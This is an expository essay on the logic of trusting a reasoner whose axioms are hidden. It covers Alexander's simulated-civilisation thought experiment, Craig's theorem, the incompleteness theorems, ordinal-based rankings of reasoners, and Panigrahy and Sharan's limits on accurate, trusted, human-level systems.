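# Justifying trust in a reasoner whose axioms cannot be inspected

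## What does it mean to have a reasoner but not its axioms?

A reasoner is any process that outputs statements or answers, such as a computer program, a trained model, or a population inside a simulation. A mathematician who doubts a theorem can ask which axioms (the unproved statements a theory starts from) it rests on, then check the proof line by line. With some reasoners, however, people can read the answers but not the assumptions behind them. Logic, complexity theory (the study of how much computation a task needs), and epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief) all address what could justify believing those answers. Possible justifications include a proof that the reasoner never errs, a check of each answer, questioning, a good record, and an account of how the reasoner came to be.

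Samuel Alexander (2018), in *Mathematical Shortcomings in a Simulated Universe*, describes an extreme case. Programmers simulate a human-like civilisation in enough detail that its inhabitants begin to do mathematics. A monolith with a keyboard descends among them, with instructions to type in mathematical axioms, always the strongest they can think of and never a false one. Since the simulation is deterministic and the programmers have its full source code, they can derive a program that lists every axiom the inhabitants will ever type. Alexander calls this list L. Running the simulation might take an impractical amount of computation, but it is possible to reason about what L contains without running it.

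Whether the programmers should believe L depends on the civilisation. Frightened inhabitants might never touch the keyboard, in which case L is empty and contains no errors. Others might type "1 = 0" straight away, just to see what happens. The programmers can try to improve L by giving the inhabitants huge brains, vast energy reserves and encouraging messages hidden in their world. They can also send decoy monoliths that punish anyone who types a falsehood, though only falsehoods chosen in advance, because no program can compute the full set of them. Alexander argues that the recorded mathematics will still be either untrustworthy or weaker than the programmers' own. Even without that argument, the programmers know every rule of the process but seem to have no idea what its axioms are.

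### Soundness, consistency and lists

A reasoner is sound if it never outputs a false statement. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) describes some toy machines that illustrate this. One lists nothing, so it is trivially sound but useless. Another lists every formula, including "0 ≠ 0", so it is unsound. A third lists exactly the consequences of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, and is both sound and useful.

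A reasoner is consistent if it never outputs statements that contradict one another. Every sound reasoner is consistent, since two contradictory statements cannot both be true, but a consistent reasoner may still be unsound. For example, a machine that outputs only "there are finitely many primes" is consistent, but its one statement is false.

A set is computably enumerable if some program lists its members, possibly forever. It is decidable if some program can take any candidate and determine, in finite time, whether it belongs. For example, a program can list all the computer programs that eventually stop by running every program in rotation, a few steps each, and printing the name of each one that stops. A program not yet on the list may appear later or never, and the list gives no way to tell which. L has the same drawback. If a program could also list a set's non-members, the set would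 be decidable, because every candidate would eventually appear on one list or the other. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that some sets have a program that lists them and no program that decides them.

A person has code access to a reasoner when she knows its program, or its dynamics and starting state, but cannot read axioms off it. She has answer access when she sees only its outputs. The programmers in Alexander's story have code access. A stranger who finds a printout of L's first hundred lines, without knowing where it came from, has answer access to the same reasoner.

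### Why code is not a set of axioms

Unlike an axiom, a line of code that moves a simulated particle makes no claim about sets or numbers, so it is neither true nor false.

Logicians also require that an algorithm be able to tell whether any given statement is an axiom of a formal system and whether each step of a proof follows the system's rules. PA meets this requirement even though it has infinitely many axioms (one instance of the principle of induction for every formula of its language), because an algorithm can check whether a statement has the right form. L may well not meet it, since the only general way to find out whether a statement belongs to L is to wait for it to appear.

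There is, however, a way to construct axioms from any such list. The logician William Craig published it in 1953. *Craig's theorem* (Putnam, 1979) states that every theory with a computably enumerable set of axioms also has a decidable one. A theory here is a set of statements that includes everything that follows from them.

Suppose a program lists the axioms A1, A2, A3 and so on. The construction replaces the nth axiom with n copies of itself joined by "and", so A1 stays as it is and A2 becomes "A2 and A2". Each new statement is logically equivalent to the old one, so the same theorems follow. But the number of copies now shows the statement's place in the list, which makes the new set decidable. For example, to test whether "7 is prime and 7 is prime and 7 is prime" is in the new set, we run the program until it has printed three statements. The sentence is in the set exactly when the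 third statement is "7 is prime" or the first is the whole sentence.

*Craig's Trick and a Non-Sequential System for the Lambek Calculus* (Kuznetsov, Lugovaya and Ryzhova, 2018) gives a version of the trick that needs no parsing. The nth new axiom is at least n symbols long, so a candidate of 40 symbols can only match one of the first 40. The trick requires only that the logic have a mechanical way to turn any statement into a longer equivalent one, as ordinary logic does. The paper also proves that the trick fails for the Lambek calculus, a logic used in linguistics, but that exception does not affect standard mathematics.

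With the monolith, a person waiting for the thirteenth entry will wait forever if the civilisation dies out after twelve. The program can avoid this by also listing the logical consequences of the entries, which never run out.

L therefore has axioms in the logician's sense, but they give no further reason to trust the reasoner. "A and A and A" is true exactly when A is true, so if the fifth entry in L is false, the fifth manufactured axiom is false too. We find the thousandth axiom by running the reasoner up to its thousandth output. Ketland, in *Craig's Theorem*, calls the new theory parasitic on the original and quotes the philosopher Hartry Field, who dismissed such constructions as "bizarre trickery". Field was responding to some philosophers of science who had hoped to use the theorem to remove a theory's unobservable entities and keep only its observable consequences. He complained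 that the result explains nothing in terms of a few basic principles. His complaint also applies here, because someone who asks for a reasoner's axioms presumably wants a few principles that she can understand and judge.

A shorter list of axioms would not necessarily help either. According to *finite axiomatisation*, a message on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Stephen Kleene proved in 1952 that almost any listable theory has a finite set of axioms, provided one may add new predicate symbols to the language. One such set can combine a little arithmetic, a description of the listing program, and axioms that amount to "if the program lists a statement, that statement holds". This set is short enough to read in full, but it still assumes that the program's statements hold, which is the assumption that was in doubt.

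### The halting problem and the incompleteness theorems

The classical results about the limits of axiom systems assume that the axioms are decidable. Craig's theorem is useful here only because it extends those results to any reasoner whose outputs a program can list, regardless of how the reasoner works internally.

The halting problem is the task of telling, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the usual proof. If such a tester existed, a second program could take the code of any program, use the tester to check whether that program stops when given its own code, and then do the opposite. The second program, given its own code, would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible. The proof assumes only the standard definition of a program as a Turing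 machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. The broader conclusion that no mechanical method would work also requires the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out every mechanical procedure. Nobody can strictly prove that thesis, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one.

The result concerns methods that must work for all programs, and for many individual programs the answer is easy. Turing also showed that no general method can tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, a question uncomfortably close to whether the inhabitants will ever type "1 = 0".

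Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems with decidable axioms and mechanical rules. If such a system is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then some statement in its language can be neither proved nor refuted in the system. Seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication are enough, but addition alone is not, because the theory of addition without multiplication is complete. Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

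By the second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove the statement that expresses its own consistency. The standard proofs need somewhat more arithmetic than those seven axioms supply, and they need the statement to express consistency in the natural way. Rosser devised an artificial definition of "provable" that picks out the same theorems as the normal one in any consistent system, but lets the system prove its own "consistency". Both theorems are about what one particular system can prove. A different system may well prove the missing statement, so neither theorem shows that some truths are unprovable in every system.

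The second theorem also gives a better example of a consistent but unsound reasoner. Suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is consistent too. A machine listing the enlarged theory's consequences could then run forever without producing a contradiction, even though the added axiom is false.

### Being sound, proving it and having reason to believe it

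A person who says she wants to trust L may mean that she wants L to be sound, wants to be able to prove it sound, or wants to be justified in believing it sound. These are easy to confuse, but one can hold without the others.

Soundness depends only on a reasoner's outputs and the facts. *The Limits of Human Mathematics* (Salmon, 2001) mentions a room full of monkeys at typewriters whose output happens to match that of a theorem-listing machine. If the machine is sound, so are the monkeys, even though nobody would have had any reason to believe them beforehand.

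Whether a machine can be proved sound depends on the theory used for the proof. The machine that lists the consequences of PA is sound, but as Alexander notes, it does not list the general claim that the statements it lists are true. Set theory can prove that PA is sound, but anyone who relies on that proof must trust set theory, which assumes much more than PA does.

Suppose a device prints a single sentence, "ZFC is consistent", where ZFC is the standard axiom system for set theory. If the sentence is true, the device is sound, but ZFC cannot prove that the device is sound, because doing so would mean proving its own consistency. A person might still have reason to believe the device is sound, since mathematicians have worked in set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction in ZFC. That record is some evidence, though not a proof, and how much weight it deserves is open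 to dispute.

A belief can also be justified when the reasoner that produced it is unsound. Somebody whose calculator has been right ten thousand times is surely justified in believing its next answer, even though a rare fault may make that answer wrong. A proof of soundness does not justify belief for anyone who doubts the axioms it uses or the program that checked it, and even the small checking kernel inside a proof assistant requires some trust. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, is an obstacle to having the reasoner prove its own soundness.

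Gödel made a similar distinction in a 1951 lecture, which Salmon quotes at length. Gödel argued that if a finite rule produced all the axioms that humans could ever find evident, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produces is correct. At most they could know it "with empirical certainty", by checking enough cases or by some other kind of induction. In a note he added that the physical working of the thinking mechanism might still be completely understandable, but the insight that it must always lead to correct results would exceed human reason. People would then have full access to the code and understand it, but be unable to prove it sound. The philosopher George Boolos objected that it is unclear what it means for a mind to be equivalent to a machine. Salmon thinks the argument doesn't need machines at all. Either way, it covers only a rule that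 captures all of humanly provable mathematics, and a machine that lists the consequences of PA captures far less.

### A population, a network and a sealed box

The programmers have all the code for the simulated population, but they may not have any of its answers. If the simulation takes too much computation to run, L is still a definite list, but nobody has seen any of it.

A trained neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusted to fit data. Someone who has those numbers has code access, and hers is more practical than that of Alexander's programmers because she can put questions to the network, change a number and ask again. If the network picks its words partly at random, she can make it deterministic by fixing the random draws. She can follow every multiplication, but the numbers are still not axioms, any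 more than the rules for simulated particles are. A customer who uses the same network through a company's website has only answer access, so the kind of access depends on who is asking as much as on the reasoner.

A sealed device gives its owner the least information. The owner sees only questions going in and answers coming out, and cannot even be sure that a program is at work inside. In 1939 Turing described oracle machines, which consult a source of answers that no program could compute. He defined them mathematically, without saying how to build one, and the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis would rule them out, but that thesis is a hypothesis about physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work showing that closed timelike curves, paths that loop back into their own past, would make the halting problem solvable if they existed. If the device contained something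 like this, its answers might not form a computably enumerable set. Craig's construction would then have no program to start from, and the incompleteness theorems might not apply.

Even if the box holds an ordinary computer, its owner has only finitely many answers at any time, and infinitely many programs would give those same answers but differ on the next one. Someone with the code can write "the statements this program lists are consistent" as an exact sentence of arithmetic, with the program spelled out inside it, and then try to prove that sentence or adopt it as a new axiom. The owner can't write that sentence, because she can refer to the program only as whatever is in the box.

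## Can a reasoner we know to be sound know more than we do?

Someone who has a reasoner's code can write down the claim that everything the reasoner will ever list is true. Alexander uses this to pose a dilemma for the programmers of the simulated civilisation. Suppose they know that every axiom typed into the monolith is true. Then they know that "all statements in L are true", which he calls Φ. Φ implies every axiom in L and seems to go beyond all of them, so the programmers know more mathematics than the inhabitants have recorded. If the inhabitants' axioms are at least as strong as the programmers' knowledge, the programmers cannot know that those axioms are true. So either the programmers cannot trust the recorded mathematics, or it is weaker than their own.

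Alexander finds this paradoxical, because the programmers lack the huge brains and vast energy reserves they can give the inhabitants. He suspects that the programmers' two goals conflict, because increasing the reward for strong axioms makes it more likely that somebody types a false one, while increasing the punishment for falsehoods makes the inhabitants more timid.

"Untrustworthy" has a narrow meaning here. The argument shows only that we cannot both have the code of a civilisation stronger than ours and know that its list contains no errors. Such a civilisation might still list only truths forever. Gödel left room for the same possibility in his 1951 lecture and in a 1972 remark quoted in Krajewski (2020), *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*.

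Alexander sometimes claims more than this. He imagines humanity choosing one permanent axiom every thousand years and taking every precaution against error. He concludes that the precautions "apparently must fail", since otherwise they would also work for the people we simulate. But they could work in both worlds. It follows only that nobody who has the code but knows no more mathematics than the choosers could know that the precautions had worked.

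Alexander also raises two technical problems with the argument from Φ. The first is that the inhabitants type their axioms in the language of set theory, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in that language picks out exactly its true sentences. There may therefore be no way to express Φ in that language and compare it with what they typed. The second is that L might already contain a sentence equivalent to Φ, through a self-referential trick like the one Gödel used, and then the programmers would not be ahead. Alexander avoids both problems by replacing Φ with a claim about infinite numbers.

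### Counting past the finite numbers

The ordinals continue the whole numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on. After all of those comes ω·2, and much later ω² and ω^ω. For any set of ordinals there is a smallest ordinal greater than all its members. No sequence of ordinals can go down forever. From ω, the first step down lands on a finite number, say a million, and then at most a million steps remain. From ω·2, the first step might land on ω plus a million, but within a million more steps the sequence reaches ω or a finite number, and from there it must end as before.

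In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) names ordinals with computer programs that print other programs. A program is an ordinal notation if everything it prints is an ordinal notation. Such a program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals its outputs stand for.

The program "End" stops immediately and prints nothing. It has no outputs that could break the rule, so it is a notation, and it stands for 0. The program "Print('End')" prints "End", so it stands for 1, and a program that prints "Print('End')" stands for 2. Reaching ω takes a loop that starts with the text "End", prints it, wraps it in "Print", and repeats with the result forever. Its outputs stand for 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the loop stands for ω.

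A program that prints this loop stands for ω+1. If we start the same kind of loop from the program for ω instead of from "End", we get ω·2. A loop that prints the programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on stands for ω². Alexander gives exercises that continue to ε₀, the smallest ordinal ε for which ω^ε = ε, and then invites the reader to go far beyond it.

The definition sounds circular, so Alexander specifies the smallest set of programs that satisfies the rule. This excludes a program that prints its own code, because such a program would qualify only if it were already in the set.

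No program prints all the notations and nothing else. If one did, everything it printed would be a notation, so the program would be a notation too. It would then have to print itself, so the ordinal it stands for would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible. Any sound reasoner whose outputs a program can list must therefore miss some notations. Alexander uses this to measure reasoners. A reasoner's rank is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation, where knowing a notation means knowing that the program is one. Alexander calls this ordinal the reasoner's intelligence, but this report uses "rank" because the word assumes less.

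### Why the reasoner that vouches ranks higher

The theorem concerns idealised reasoners with unlimited time. Such a reasoner knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, and everything it knows is true. The only thing it must know about notations is that a program is a notation if everything the program prints is a notation.

Alexander says that reasoner A totally endorses reasoner B when A knows both B's truthfulness and B's code. A knows B's truthfulness when, for every statement in their shared language, A knows that if B knows the statement, it is true. A knows B's code when, for every property the language can express, there is a program that A knows to list exactly the things B knows to have that property.

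If A totally endorses B, then A has a higher rank than B. The proof goes as follows.

1. Take the property of being a notation. Since A knows B's code, there is a program P that A knows to list exactly the programs B knows to be notations.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything P lists is a notation.
3. A knows the rule about notations, so A knows that P is itself a notation.
4. Whatever A knows is true, so P really does list B's notations and nothing else. P therefore stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of them, which is B's rank.
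5. A's rank is greater than every ordinal for which A knows a notation, and P is one of those notations. So A's rank is greater than B's.

For example, suppose the only notations B knows are "End" and "Print('End')", which stand for 0 and 1. Then B's rank is 2. P prints those two programs, so it also stands for 2. A knows that P is a notation, so A's rank is at least 3.

B cannot know that P is a notation. If it did, P would have to list itself and would therefore stand for an ordinal greater than itself. So "P is a notation" is a truth that A knows and B never lists, and it can replace Φ in the dilemma. Set theory can express this sentence, so Tarski's theorem is not an obstacle, and if L is sound, self-reference could not have put the sentence into L.

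A can write P without running B. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) describes a general program that simulates any given reasoner waking up in an empty room with orders to list notations forever. A gets P by pasting B's code into that program. This only requires editing text, so A can do it even if running P would take an impractical amount of computation.

The proof does not need all of the theorem's assumptions. It still works if A doubts its own truthfulness. The language does not contain addition or multiplication, so the result does not depend on a Gödel sentence. No step requires A to be a machine, so the conclusion would apply to human beings even if human minds were not machines.

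A also needs to trust B only about notations. If we know that a reasoner is right about ordinary arithmetic but don't know whether it is right about notations, the theorem does not apply, and the reasoner might outrank us. If we also have its code and know that it never lists a false statement of arithmetic, we know that it is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, an idealised reasoner with enough arithmetic cannot prove this about itself. We therefore still know a truth that the reasoner misses, but we no longer have a reason to think that we rank higher.

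### No endless chain of endorsement

Ranks are ordinals, which cannot decrease forever, so there is no infinite sequence of reasoners in which each totally endorses the next. Alexander points out that this corollary can be stated without rank, so it should interest even readers who doubt that rank measures anything well. It also follows that no two reasoners can totally endorse each other, because each would have to outrank the other, and that no reasoner can totally endorse itself, which the logician William Reinhardt had already shown.

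A chain of endorsements can still go upward without end. A may totally endorse B while a higher-ranked reasoner totally endorses A, and so on. Somebody who relies on A's endorsement of B can ask who endorses A, but any reasoner that does will rank higher still. At some point she will have to trust a reasoner for a reason other than endorsement.

Alexander argues that the infinite descending chains of theories logicians have constructed are not counterexamples, because those constructions only work in languages weaker than the one his reasoners use.

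Alexander compares the corollary to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent for each member. Even a plant that normally keeps its pollen enclosed may release some when a storm damages it, and so occasionally cross with another plant. In his version, reasoners create other reasoners, and there cannot be an infinite line of truthful reasoners in which each creates the next and knows both its code and that it is truthful. Assuming that a lone creator always knows the code of what it makes, if every creator in an infinite line of truthful reasoners knows that its creation is truthful, some members of the line must have had more than one creator.

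Alexander considers several ways around this. Picking one of several programs at random does not help, because a creator that knows in advance that the result will be truthful must know this about every program on the list, so all of them rank below it. Letting the creation learn from the world after it starts running does not help either, because at any moment it has made only finitely many observations, and somebody could tell the creator what they were. The theorem does allow the creation to be much faster and better at practical problems. Alexander compares this case to mathematicians Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris's hydra game, in which the monster seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies if the player keeps cutting.

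He takes these results as grounds for scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. He argues that a designer who wants an intelligent machine will design it to believe no mathematical falsehoods, and will therefore know that it is truthful. But a designer can aim for truthfulness without knowing that it has succeeded. A designer that has the machine's code and only hopes the machine is truthful could create one that outranks its designer. People who train neural networks are in this position at best, since they have the network's numbers but no assurance that it never makes a mathematical error, so the theorem sets no limit on the rank of what they build.

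### Learning from a reasoner we outrank

As Alexander notes, a reasoner with a higher rank need not know everything that a lower-ranked one knows. A pocket calculator has rank 0 because it lists no notations. Its owner may know exactly how it works and that it is always right, but she still uses it to multiply two twelve-digit numbers.

The same applies to L. The standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets, but one of the inhabitants' axioms might. Programmers who knew that L was sound would know that any answer in L was correct, but they would have to run the simulation to find out what the answer was, or whether L had one. An idealised reasoner with unlimited time could run it for as long as necessary, but real programmers could not, so they might rank above the inhabitants and still have a great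 deal to learn from them.

The programmers may not know how large an ordinal P stands for. They know that P is a notation because they trust L, but they would have to work out what the inhabitants will type to find out which ordinal it names. If L is empty, P prints nothing and stands for zero.

The programmers also get P only because they trust L. Before they knew that L was sound, they might have ranked far below it. Once they know this, P becomes one of their own notations and they move ahead. This takes no great intelligence, because they are adding one short inference to what may be a million years of the inhabitants' mathematics. That removes much of the paradox about huge brains and energy reserves.

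If the programmers are wrong to trust L, the added line may be wrong too. Suppose a program prints its own code, and an inhabitant mistakenly types that it is a notation. P will then print that program, so P will not be a notation, and the programmers will believe a new falsehood. Alexander raises a similar worry that, among less idealised reasoners, a well-behaved one might accept false notations from another it trusts and so become "infected by error". The proof shows what follows from knowing that a reasoner is truthful, but it gives no method for finding out whether it is.

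### Do ordinals measure intelligence?

Alexander argues that naming larger ordinals takes pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalise. A person who has written programs for ω+1, ω+2 and ω+3 could continue indefinitely, but to reach ω·2 she has to notice the pattern and write a program that captures the whole of it. To reach ω² she has to do this again with a larger pattern. Alexander compares the ordinals to a ladder for measuring reasoners. On a good ladder, every reasoner should have some rung it cannot reach, and this ladder meets that requirement because no program can list all the ordinal notations. Logicians already use ordinals in a similar way to measure the strength of mathematical theories.

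He prefers ordinals to ordinary numbers because of a thought experiment in which a master reasoner spends eternity designing other reasoners, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all deliberately less intelligent than itself. If intelligence were an ordinary number and each design scored at least one point more than the last, the designs would eventually overtake their designer. With ordinals they need not, because 1, 2, 3 and so on can increase forever and remain below ω.

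He concedes that intelligence may have many dimensions. A reasoner could be good at solving problems and bad at naming ordinals. He compares his measure to an IQ score and suggests that a term like "mathematical-knowledge-level" might fit better.

Even that term may claim too much, because a reasoner can get a high rank from a single fact. Suppose one reasoner works out notations for every ordinal below ω^ω but for no others, so its rank is ω^ω. Another knows nothing about ordinals except one true sentence that somebody gave it, that a certain program for ω^ω is a notation. It repeats that sentence and so has rank ω^ω+1, but few people would call it more intelligent than the first. When Alexander's dilemma describes the inhabitants' mathematics as "weaker than our own", "weaker" can only mean lower in rank. The inhabitants could still be far better than us at geometry, algebra and everything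 else.

Alexander notes that his use of ordinals resembles an earlier one by the statistician I. J. Good, in a dispute about whether human minds are machines. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had argued in 1961 that they are not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas reasoned that any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic has a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. Because a human can see that this sentence is true, he concluded that the machine is not equivalent to a human mind.

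In *Human and Machine Logic*, a reply first published in 1967, Good (2003) argued that constructing Gödel sentences is mechanical. A second machine could add the missing sentence to the first machine's axioms, then add the new system's Gödel sentence, and so on. Another could add the whole infinite series at once, which corresponds to reaching the ordinal ω, and the process can then continue to ω+1 and beyond. Good concluded that Gödel's theorem is not enough to put minds above machines, and that anyone who wants to do so must argue from counting through the infinite ordinals. He believed that a sufficiently well-written program could count as far as any person. According to Krajewski's summary, Good's 1969 note "Gödel's Theorem is a Red Herring" also argues that the issue is this kind of counting, not Gödel's theorem.

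In *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder*, Lucas (2003) objected that Good had misunderstood the contest. Lucas claimed only that no specified machine matches a given person, not that minds always beat machines. A second machine that can produce the first one's Gödel sentence has a Gödel sentence of its own. In a later talk, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) answered Douglas Hofstadter, who had pointed out that no program can name all the ordinals and suggested that people would run out of new ones too. Lucas replied that Hofstadter's suggestion assumes people have the same limits as machines, which is the question in dispute.

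Krajewski's objection to Lucas seems decisive. If a person finds the missing sentence by following a rule, a machine can follow the same rule. If Lucas replies that she uses a method no machine could carry out, he assumes what he set out to prove.

Alexander's theorem does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because A could be a person or a machine. But it relies on the same kind of premise as Lucas's argument. Lucas needs to know that the machine is consistent, and he says that whoever proposes it as a model of the mind must guarantee this. Krajewski objects that no program can list exactly the consistent machines, so Lucas is crediting his opponent with an ability that no machine has. The programmers of the simulation have no opponent to ask for a guarantee, so to know that L is sound, they have to find it out for themselves.

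### When nobody has all the code

The proof begins with A writing P, which requires knowing the code. Alexander describes a case in which two reasoners, S and T, build a third together, each writing part of the program and keeping that part secret from the other. Neither knows the whole code, so neither can write P, and the theorem does not rule out their creation outranking both of them. Alexander argues that if S and T trust each other, both should also be able to trust the reasoner they built.

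The theorem may still apply to an ancestor. If one earlier reasoner created both S and T, and could work out the third reasoner's code and truthfulness from theirs, it would rank above the third reasoner. S and T could also lose their reason for looking up to the third reasoner, their creation, by sharing their code. If they trust the third reasoner, each could then write P and would outrank it, even though it had not changed.

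A reasoner can have a program's code without understanding it. Paul Benacerraf objected to Lucas in 1967 that the program behind a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand well enough to construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that other mathematicians and computers could help. Alexander's construction is less demanding, because A can paste in code that it does not understand at all. But A must also know that B is truthful, and that could well require understanding how B works.

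The owner of a sealed box is in much the same position as S and T. Suppose she somehow knows that every sentence the box prints is true. She has no program for the box, so she cannot write P. Whenever the box prints that a certain program is a notation, she can add that program to the notations she knows, and her rank may rise. But at any time she has seen only finitely many answers, so the box's rank may always be higher than hers.

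Alexander gives an everyday example of trusting a reasoner without knowing its code. A mathematics professor tells an agent that ε₀ is an ordinal. The agent trusts the professor and concludes that a standard program for ε₀ is a notation. The agent cannot write a program that lists everything the professor knows, so the theorem does not apply, and the professor may well outrank the agent. A reasoner we know to be sound can therefore outrank us if we see only its answers, but not if we know its code.

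## Which questions must a trusted reasoner leave unanswered?

In Alexander's theorem, the trusted reasoner misses a truth about a notation for an ordinal, which few people would ever ask about. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, find a similar gap for the more ordinary question of whether a given computer program always stops.

The reasoner here is a system that takes questions of some kind and either answers each one or abstains, for instance by outputting "don't know". It is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, so accuracy is a form of soundness that allows abstaining. A system that uses randomness is accurate only if it has no chance of giving a wrong answer.

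A group trusts the system if each member assumes that it is accurate. This assumption may rest on a proof, on tests or on both, and it may be mistaken. The system is human-level if it has some chance of solving each question that a person can provably solve.

The theorem states that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A pocket calculator, for example, is accurate and trusted but not human-level. The theorem implies that no improvement can make it human-level while keeping it accurate and trusted.

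### A program that does the opposite

We call the system A and assume for now that it always replies and always gives the same reply to the same question. Given a program, A outputs "well-behaved" (meaning the program stops on every input), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, Gödel_program, that works as follows.

1. It runs A on Gödel_program's own code.
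2. If A outputs "well-behaved", it loops forever.
3. If A outputs anything else, it stops.

If A outputs "well-behaved", Gödel_program loops forever and A is wrong. If A outputs "not well-behaved", the program stops and A is also wrong. An accurate A must therefore output "don't know", which makes the program stop. So the program is well-behaved, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove it in a few lines. This is nearly the usual proof that no program solves the halting problem, except that here A can abstain and an observer trusts A.

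A real system might use randomness or never reply to some questions, and then Gödel_program could get stuck waiting. The general version avoids this by taking two inputs, a program P and a record T that is supposed to show every step of A examining P. It first checks, in finite time, whether the record is genuine. If the record is genuine and ends with A outputting "well-behaved", the general version runs P on the pair (P, T) and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it stops without running P. If A is accurate, P stops whenever the general version runs it, so the general version always stops too.

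If A output "well-behaved" about this new program, there would be a genuine record of A doing so. Given its own code and that record, the program would have to output "Not" followed by its own output. No finite text equals "Not" followed by itself, so the program would run forever and A would be wrong.

Panigrahy and Sharan also have a version of the argument for whether a program will stop in a reasonable time, which may be all anyone needs to know. For any time limit of T steps, a program can ask A whether that same program will stop within the limit. If A outputs that it will not, the program stops at once. Otherwise it loops forever. The program can stop only after A has output that it will not stop within T steps, so if A is accurate, the program does not stop within T steps. The proof is equally short whether T is a thousand or a trillion.

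Apart from running A, the program takes only a small fixed number of steps, c. If A took fewer than T − c steps to output that the program will not stop in time, the program would stop before the limit and A would be wrong. So A must output "don't know" if it runs for less than T − c steps. If A runs longer, it can correctly answer that the program will not stop in time, because the program will then stop only after the limit has passed. But this takes almost as long as running the program for T steps. A can't save time by using the short proof, because the program would make a quick answer false.

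The same gap appears in searches of large networks. Suppose a program lists the neighbours of each point in a network of size T, and a system must decide whether any path leads from one point to another. Some of these networks have a short proof that no path exists, but an accurate, trusted system needs nearly T steps to give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the argument to other facts about what programs do, such as whether they ever enter a state designated as harmful. This extension holds under conditions close to those of Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting problem.

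### Allowing some mistakes

Alan Turing remarked in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems state almost exactly this, but that they set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to be infallible (quoted in Charlesworth, 2019, *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*). An obvious way out, then, is to let the system make mistakes.

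A calibrated system, as Panigrahy and Sharan define it, may give some wrong answers. If it answers "halts" with probability p when asked about a particular program, that program, which may itself use randomness, must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to the answer "does not halt". If the system always abstains on a program, the definition requires nothing.

To defeat such a system, a program repeatedly runs it on the program's own code and uses a statistical test, with at most a 1% chance of error, to determine whether it outputs "halts" more than half the time. The program loops forever if the test finds that it does, and stops if the test finds that it outputs "halts" less than half the time. For example, if the system outputs "halts" 70% of the time, the program halts with probability at most 0.01, far from 0.7. If the system outputs "halts" 30% of the time,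 the program halts with probability at least 0.99, far from 0.3. At exactly 50%, the test may never finish, and the program halts with probability at most 0.1. If the system never outputs "halts", the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always abstain on this program, but their proof does not quite show that. A system that output "does not halt" 10% of the time and otherwise abstained would also never give the right answer, yet it would satisfy the definition, because the true probability of not halting is at most 0.01, which is within 0.25 of 0.1.

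The definition is also stricter than the usual notion of calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and one badly misjudged day hardly affects her calibration. Under this definition, the system has to pass on every program, including any designed to make it fail.

A theorem by Charlesworth drops the requirement of reliability. It covers anything that takes questions and sometimes answers them, whether a person, a committee or a machine, and it counts only the first answer to each question. Either no computer program can reproduce those answers, or the answerer cannot correctly state whether a particular program halts. Charlesworth takes Turing's remark as a sign that Turing did not know such a theorem was possible. Turing's main point still seems right, though, because getting a single question wrong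 is very weak evidence about a machine's intelligence.

### What does the person know that the system does not?

Suppose a verifier searches through every proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and outputs "well-behaved" when it finds a proof that a program always stops. If ZFC proves nothing false about programs, the verifier is accurate. Someone who reasons only from ZFC can't identify any well-behaved programs that the verifier misses, because it will eventually find any proof she finds. To identify more, she has to add the assumption that the verifier is accurate.

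The verifier can prove that if it is accurate, its own Gödel_program always stops, but it can't prove that it is accurate. The person's only advantage is having the verifier's accuracy as a premise. Similarly, Alexander's programmers were ahead of their simulated civilisation by one short inference.

How much she knows depends on her premise that the system is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan count her as having provably solved the question if she assumes this and it is true, whether she assumes it after a million successful tests or for no reason at all. In the ordinary sense of "prove", she has proved only that the program stops if the system is accurate. An inaccurate A might output "well-behaved", and then Gödel_program would loop forever while she remained convinced that it stops.

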